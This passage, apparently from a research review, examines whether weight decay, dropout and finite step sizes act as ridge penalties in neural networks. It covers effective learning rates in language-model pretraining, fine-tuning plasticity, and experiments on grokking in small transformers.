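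Their explanation starts from the growth of weights on separable data. Without weight decay, the cross-entropy falls towards zero and the gradients of individual examples fade, along with the randomness that comes from sampling batches. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, so at a large learning rate the loss levels off and the noise persists. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the noise then acts like an extra penalty,

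ησ² × (average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights),

where σ measures how strongly the loss still pulls on the outputs. The average in this formula is the average tangent kernel of an input with itself. In a linear model or a lazily trained network it is constant, so the penalty would do nothing there, and the ridge model has no counterpart for it.

On Tiny-ImageNet this gradient norm fell as ηλ rose, and the lowest test error occurred near ηλ = 0.005 for different combinations of η and λ. But these measurements used a running average of the weights. When the researchers instead lowered the learning rate at the end of training, the ordering of the gradient norms across learning rates reversed.

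### Why one pass leaves little to regularise

Language models usually train on each piece of text once or a few times. In a single pass, every batch is text the model has not trained on, so the batch loss before the update estimates the test loss, and its gradient estimates the gradient of the test loss. Overfitting requires repeated steps on the same examples, which let the model fit their chance patterns. Gradient noise still causes error, but this error also raises the training loss, and lowering the learning rate during training reduces it.

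Language models are commonly trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. If each predicted token counts as an example, such a model is not overparameterised, and there is little need to explain why it generalises without a penalty.

D'Angelo and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained for 50,000 steps on web text. The gap between training and test loss was close to zero even without weight decay. Weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss, whereas a ridge penalty should raise it if training minimises the loss well. A run without weight decay reproduced the whole loss curve when its learning rate was adjusted to give the same η/‖w‖.

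The match held only in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the adjusted runs diverged. Weight decay also prevented divergence in separate runs with longer passages of text at a learning rate of 0.001. Weight decay therefore has a numerical benefit beyond its effect on the effective learning rate.

### Effective learning rate without exact scale invariance

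Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are not exactly scale invariant. Each block removes the scale of its input h, then adds its output to the original h. Doubling the weights that produced h therefore doubles h but not the block's output, so the block contributes relatively less to the sum. Doubling the output matrix also doubles the scores for the next word, which makes the predictions more confident.

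The effective learning rate still tracks the training loss closely, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with learning-rate schedules that rose, fell or oscillated relative to a reference run, and after every step they rescaled each weight matrix so that η/‖W‖_F matched the reference. Across 26 comparisons, with models from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimisers, the average difference in loss had a median of 0.0025 and never exceeded 0.005. For comparison, in a 124-million-parameter Llama model, changing only the random initial weights produced a difference of 0.011, and changing only the order of the data produced one of 0.016.

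They also compared AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1 and with none. At the same learning rates, the losses of the two runs diverged from each other. When they adapted the learning rate of the run without weight decay to match the effective learning rate of the other run, the average difference in loss fell to 0.0048.

Scale invariance does not explain why the match is so precise. Removing the normalisation of queries and keys (the vectors a transformer compares to decide which earlier words to attend to) raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Then fixing the learned gains of the other normalisation layers raised it to 0.018, even though this made the network more scale invariant. Faster oscillations in the learning rate and norm also weakened the match. Liu and colleagues suspect that some slow process compensates for changes in scale, but the mechanism is unknown.

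The effective rate also explains why weight decay often helps only late in training. Weight decay keeps the effective rate higher, which speeds up learning but adds noise, so the loss is higher at first. When the effective rate falls, the noise fades and the loss ends up lower. Liu and colleagues used this account to reach a lower final loss than a run with weight decay of 0.3. They kept the weight norm close to that run's early in training and then let it grow faster, which a ridge penalty would have discouraged.

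### Changing the decay during training

The usual schedule lowers the learning rate η during training but keeps λ constant. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, multiplies λ by the current learning rate divided by its peak. With constant λ, the equilibrium norm is proportional to √(η/λ), so the weights shrink as η falls, and the relative step size falls only in proportion to √η. With scaled λ, the norm stays roughly constant and the relative step size falls in proportion to η. If the learning rate drops to a tenth of its peak, relative steps drop to about 32 per cent of their size at the peak with constant λ, and to 10 per cent with scaled λ.

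Apte used the Muon optimiser to train mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 72 to 930 million parameters and were trained on about 600 tokens per active parameter. At the largest size, the scaled version matched the standard run's best validation loss after 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, about 30 per cent fewer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a steeper late fall in the effective rate also helped.

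Other methods control the norm without weight decay. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, remove the part of each Muon update that points along the current weights, so at a constant learning rate the norm grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. In long runs of dense models with 160 and 400 million parameters, this gave a lower validation loss than a version of Muon that holds the norm fixed, with an estimated saving in training data of up to about 15 per cent. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, obtained the benefits of weight decay by controlling the rotation of the weights directly.

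Weight decay also affects whether a learning rate tuned on a small model suits a larger one. A standard rule lowers the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. In Llama models of up to a billion parameters, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found that the tuned rate transferred well if they raised λ by the same factor, which kept ηλ constant, and poorly if they left λ alone. Raising λ keeps the relative size of the steps the same, whereas reading λ as a ridge coefficient would imply that wider models need a stronger penalty.

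### Effects on later fine-tuning

A match in training loss does not guarantee a match in everything else the model has learned. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them on the same tasks. These were the best values among those they tried:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining validation loss | Best λ for accuracy after fine-tuning on reasoning |
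|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, raising λ from its usual default of 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the fine-tuned model. Stronger decay kept this advantage when Han and colleagues also varied the pretraining learning rate. That makes a poorly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation, but they did not match effective learning rates at each training step, so the cause is still unknown.

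Some of the effects they measured do resemble regularisation. After training, the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text was steadily smaller at higher λ. Stronger decay also lowered the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, by roughly half at λ = 1.0, though at the default of 0.1 the matrices stayed close to full rank. Theory predicts this effect because a ridge penalty on two factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as in two-layer linear networks. The prediction assumes that the scale of the product matters, which is not the case if the network normalises queries and keys.

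### Where weight decay still acts as a penalty

If the scale of the weights affects the output, weight decay can constrain the function directly, as a ridge penalty does. This can help when the dataset is small or training repeats it many times, because there is then a gap between training and test error to reduce. The 200-example experiment by Wei, Lee and colleagues was such a case.

Weight decay helps larger unnormalised networks, but often only modestly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a ResNet32 from 85.5 to 86.6 per cent without batch normalisation or data augmentation. With batch normalisation, it raised accuracy from 86.1 to 90.7 per cent.

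Stronger weight decay can also help language models that train on repeated data. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which it improved the pretraining loss over several passes. But training for many passes does not by itself mean that weight decay is acting as a ridge penalty. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 for up to 500 passes, weight decay lowered its test error even though the network still fitted every training image. Their other runs show that such a gain can depend on the learning rate.

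### Low-rank decay

A penalty can change the function of a scale-invariant layer only by changing the direction of its weights. Ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value of a matrix by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, proposes subtracting the same amount from every singular value instead, which is a step on the nuclear norm. For singular values of 2 and 0.3, a decay factor of 0.9 gives 1.8 and 0.27 and leaves their ratio at 0.15. Subtracting 0.1 gives 1.9 and 0.2 and lowers the ratio to 0.105. Repeating the subtraction eventually reduces the smaller value to zero.

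Li tested low-rank decay on a two-layer transformer with normalised queries and keys. The task was addition modulo 97, a standard task for studying grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Trained on 40 per cent of all number pairs, the network reached a test accuracy above 95 per cent within 3,000 steps with low-rank decay, but remained below 50 per cent with ordinary decay. The effective rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps.

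Li argues that ordinary weight decay stops having an effect once the network has fitted the training data and the loss gradient vanishes. This is strictly true only if the gradient is exactly zero, because shrinking the weights enlarges whatever gradient remains. The experiments are also preliminary, since they rest mainly on one small task, were not repeated with different random seeds, and do not establish that the fall in rank caused the better generalisation.

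## Measured in trained networks: dropout and delayed generalisation

Researchers have tested the ridge account directly on small nonlinear networks. Rudoler and colleagues estimate the hidden penalty from a trained network's gradients, then check whether an explicit penalty of that strength has the same effect. Other groups ask whether weight decay, by shrinking the weights, causes grokking, the delayed generalisation in Li's experiment.

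### Estimating a penalty from the leftover gradient

Rudoler and colleagues estimate a hidden penalty R with the method they used to recover the penalty of early stopping in linear regression. They assume that the trained weights θ minimise L + R, where L is the training loss, so ∇R(θ) = −∇L(θ).

For a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖², the gradient is 2λθ. This gives one equation per weight but only one unknown, so they choose the λ with the smallest squared error:

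λ = −(∇L·θ) / (2‖θ‖²).

They also compute the share of the loss gradient's squared norm that the penalty explains, which for a ridge penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between −∇L and θ. With weights (3, 4) and a loss gradient of (−0.5, 0), the estimate is λ = 0.03 and the share is 36 per cent. A ridge penalty shrinks both weights in proportion to their size, so it explains only part of a gradient that acts on one of them.

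The method also recovered known mixtures of squared and absolute-value penalties in deep ReLU networks, except where the penalties were very weak or so strong that most weights were close to zero.

### Dropout on MNIST

In linear regression, dropout is close to a ridge penalty. Suppose that training removes each feature with probability p at every step and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. The average squared error is then the ordinary squared error plus

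p/(1 − p) × Σ wⱼ² × (mean square of feature j).

This is a ridge penalty with a separate strength for each feature. A feature twice the typical size gets four times the typical penalty, so a single λ matches it exactly only if all features have the same mean square.

To see how much of this carries over to deep networks, Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU classifiers on 54,000 MNIST images. The networks had three or five hidden layers of 128, 256 or 512 units. They trained each combination of depth and width at eight dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, with ten random seeds per rate and no weight decay or batch normalisation. Training continued until the loss stopped improving, which took a median of 10,100 epochs. They then switched dropout off, computed the gradient over all the training images and fitted λ.

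In the narrower networks, the fitted λ rose sharply at high dropout rates, as expected if dropout acts like a ridge penalty. In the wider networks, it was generally smaller and stayed flat or fell. In both cases, the ridge term explained only a small share of the squared gradient.

All 480 estimates of λ were positive, even for the networks trained without dropout. The loss function probably explains this. Larger weights still reduce cross-entropy after a classifier has fitted its data, so the remaining gradient points partly along the weights even without a hidden penalty. A positive λ is therefore weak evidence of regularisation.

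Rudoler and colleagues also tried replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. They took the ten networks with three hidden layers of 256 units and a dropout rate of 0.3, went back to the same initial weights and trained again without dropout:

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| Neither dropout nor a penalty | 97.86% |
| Fitted ridge penalty | 97.85% |

The network with the ridge penalty was less accurate than its dropout counterpart for all ten seeds. The two disagreed on a median of 1.655 per cent of the test images, although both classified every training image correctly.

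The fitted penalties were between about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, so retraining with them was almost the same as training without a penalty. The experiment shows that the ridge penalty estimated by gradient matching cannot replace dropout. Rudoler and colleagues did not tune the coefficient, so the experiment does not show whether a much stronger ridge, tuned on held-out images, would recover some of the lost half point.

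### Discrete steps penalise large gradients

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived a different hidden penalty, which arises because gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Let h be the step size, g the gradient of the loss at the current weights, and H the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

1. Gradient flow for a time h changes the weights by −hg + (h²/2)Hg, plus smaller terms. The second term arises because the gradient changes along the way.
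2. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −hg. Compared with gradient flow, it adds a movement of −(h²/2)Hg.
3. Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖². Gradient flow would produce the same extra movement if the loss contained the additional term (h/4)‖g‖².

Gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on the loss plus (h/4)‖g‖², where h is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss. This extra term penalises the gradient, not the weights, and is zero at every exact fit. It changes which exact fit training reaches by changing the path.

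In linear regression, the implicit penalty from gradient descent with step size h speeds up the approach to the least-squares coefficient along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue s by a factor of about 1 + hs/2. Unlike a ridge penalty, it does not shrink the coefficients.

In a model with several layers, the gradient penalty can lower the norm. Barrett and Dherin use a model whose output is the product of two weights, ab, times the input. With input 1, their penalty equals (h/2)(a² + b²) times the loss, which is a ridge penalty that fades as the fit improves. These are the solutions for a target of ab = 1 and a start at a = 3, b = 0:

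| Method | a² + b² at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 9.22 |
| Gradient descent, h = 0.1 | 9.13 |
| Gradient descent, h = 0.2 | 8.38 |
| Vanishing ridge penalty, global minimum | 2 |

Larger steps lead to smaller weights, but steps much above 0.2 make training unstable long before the norm gets close to the ridge solution.

Rudoler and colleagues recovered the coefficient h/4 from networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST. They compared single steps of gradient descent with an accurate simulation of gradient flow over the same time, and regressed the difference on Hg. For small steps and a smooth loss, the match follows from the derivation above, so the experiment tests the estimation method, not the effect on generalisation. Barrett and Dherin tested generalisation by adding the gradient penalty explicitly when training a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and found that test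 accuracy rose. Their theory covers full-batch training with moderate step sizes.

### Grokking and the weight-decay account

Alethea Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on tasks such as addition modulo 97, where the network receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to output the remainder of their sum after division by 97. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs. It soon gets every training pair right, while its accuracy on the remaining pairs stays low. Thousands of steps later, accuracy on those pairs rises quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

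A common explanation relies on weight decay:

1. The network first memorises the training pairs, which takes large weights.
2. The loss gradient is then close to zero, but weight decay continues to shrink the weights at every step.
3. A structured solution, which represents the numbers with a few sine and cosine waves, produces equally good outputs from smaller weights. As decay makes memorisation harder to sustain, training moves to the structured solution.

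In this account, a ridge penalty correctly predicts the solution that training reaches, and the delay is the time the weights take to shrink. If decay alone acts, the squared norm falls from V₁ to V₂ in about ln(V₁/V₂)/(2ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, tested this kind of formula with a one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs modulo 97. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each setting:

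| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step at which test accuracy passed 99% | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

With the norms in the table, weight decay alone would take about 9,700 steps at a setting of 0.1 and 1,150 steps at 1.0. The measured delays between memorisation and grokking were about 12,100 and 1,000 steps. This rough agreement supports the account, although the loss gradient clearly plays a part too. In a separate set of runs at a decay of 1.0, the squared norm fell towards its final level by about 0.14 per cent per step. Decay alone would give 0.2 per cent, because the squared norm falls twice as fast as the weights. The measured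 rate is therefore slower than decay alone would produce, although the researchers compared it with 0.1 per cent and credited AdamW with speeding it up.

The failures at the two ends of the table have different causes. With decay of 0.01, the formula implies a delay of roughly 100,000 steps, but the runs stopped after 15,000, so they do not show that weak decay prevents grokking. With decay of 5.0, the decay was too strong for the network to memorise the training data.

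The range of weight decay that works depends on the set-up. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a wider transformer on 20 per cent of the same pairs and found the shortest average delay at a decay of 5.0. For a multilayer network trained with SGD, the best value was 0.001, and doubling it prevented memorisation.

AdamW's weight decay is not exactly a ridge penalty, because Adam rescales the loss gradient but not the decay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) instead reports 7,560 runs of plain full-batch gradient descent with a true L2 penalty, on addition modulo 23. Depending on the learning rate and penalty strength, the networks memorised the training data without generalising, grokked, fitted the data and then lost the fit, or never fitted it. A ridge penalty of the right strength can therefore produce grokking by itself.

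### Is there a threshold norm?

Manir and Rupa found that five networks with 512 units per layer grokked at similar weight sizes, with a root mean square weight between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. They concluded that the structured solution becomes accessible below a characteristic norm. They used one seed per network and did not control the norm directly, so the result is only a correlation.

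Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm. They first trained a small multilayer network on addition modulo 59 and found that it grokked at a norm of about 55, almost regardless of the training fraction. They then repeated the runs, and from a point after memorisation they rescaled all the weight matrices after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. These are the median results over 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001:

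| Norm, relative to its value in free training | Step at which the network grokked |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm, so it does not have to cross a norm threshold. Up to about 1.25 times the free value, the delay grew exponentially with the norm, lengthening by roughly half with each 5 per cent increase. With a limit of 20,000 steps, the last setting would have looked like a complete failure. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect because training soon brought the norm back.

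This is good causal evidence that a large norm slows grokking in an unnormalised network, probably because large weights make training lazier. The features then change more slowly, as in Chizat and colleagues' experiments with the output scale.

The intervention also removes the shrinkage that the weight-decay account relies on. At a constant norm, a ridge penalty has the same value for every solution, so it cannot favour any of them. But minimising the loss at a fixed norm is the constrained form of ridge regularisation, and it still favours solutions that fit well with small weights. The result therefore rules out the threshold but is consistent with the claim that the network settles on the structured solution because that solution uses its weights more efficiently.

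### Effective learning rate and matched norms

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues attribute grokking to the effective learning rate in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025). They trained a transformer without layer normalisation on addition modulo 117 and periodically rescaled its weights to their initial norm. These networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, whereas networks whose norm could change freely needed strong weight decay to do so. On this view, weight decay helps by raising the effective learning rate.

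This explanation does not fully account for the results of the clamping experiment. Truong, Doan and colleagues also varied the learning rate. At the largest norm, raising it eightfold reduced the delay only from 27,925 to 16,893 steps. With the higher rate, the steps were about five times as large relative to the weights as in the run with the smallest norm and the original learning rate, yet grokking took eleven times as long. The scale of the weights evidently affects the delay through more than the relative step size.

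When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, networks with a fixed norm and a large effective learning rate failed to generalise. The scale parameters of the normalisation layers had made the inputs to the attention mechanism too large, and the networks generalised once weight decay acted on those parameters. Truong, Doan and colleagues found that with layer normalisation the total norm at grokking varied widely, and only the norm of the output matrix stayed nearly constant. A theory based on the sum of all squared weights therefore fits normalised networks worst.

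*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as the delay law, tracks how evenly the variance of a network's representations is spread over different directions. In all ten runs, the variance concentrated in fewer directions before test accuracy rose. To separate the effect of the norm from that of the representations, the researchers then mixed the representations during training to prevent this concentration, while rescaling the weights so that their norm followed that of an ordinary run. Of 30 networks, 28 still grokked, on average about 8,300 steps later than the ordinary runs.

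Networks with the same norm can generalise after very different delays, so the norm alone does not determine when a network generalises. The evidence that variance concentration causes grokking is weaker, because mixing the representations may disrupt learning in other ways. The researchers also found multilayer networks in which the variance concentrated but grokking did not follow.

### Grokking while the weights grow

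Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that weight decay is not necessary for delayed generalisation. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113, where ordinary training without decay memorises and never generalises because of a rounding error. After memorisation, training keeps lowering the cross-entropy by scaling up the network's outputs. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives 1, so once the correct class's score leads the others by roughly 16, the computed loss is exactly zero and the part of the gradient that would raise that score disappears.

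Replacing the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows only linearly avoided the numerical error. The network then grokked without weight decay, while the norm of its weights rose substantially. Removing the part of each gradient that only scales up the outputs let the network generalise without the usual delay. Weight decay may therefore have seemed essential in many earlier experiments partly because it keeps the outputs small enough to compute the loss accurately.

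These runs show that a network can generalise without its norm falling first. They do not rule out a preference for solutions with a large margin relative to the size of their weights, because this normalised margin can improve while the norm rises. Lyu and Li's theorem describes networks in which this happens as the weights grow without limit, but it concerns losses with exponential tails, so it does not directly cover the modified loss.

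Other reports of grokking without weight decay add less evidence. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports grokking with growing norms, but in networks trained on the outputs of a teacher that had already grokked. Without the teacher, the same network trained with plain Adam did not grok within 15,000 steps. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay and in 90 per cent with a decay of 0.1.

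Weight decay may also help a network keep generalising after it has grokked. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a multilayer network trained without weight decay that grokked while its norm kept growing, but its test accuracy later collapsed. With a decay of 0.01 and otherwise identical training, the norm fell or levelled off and the network continued to generalise.
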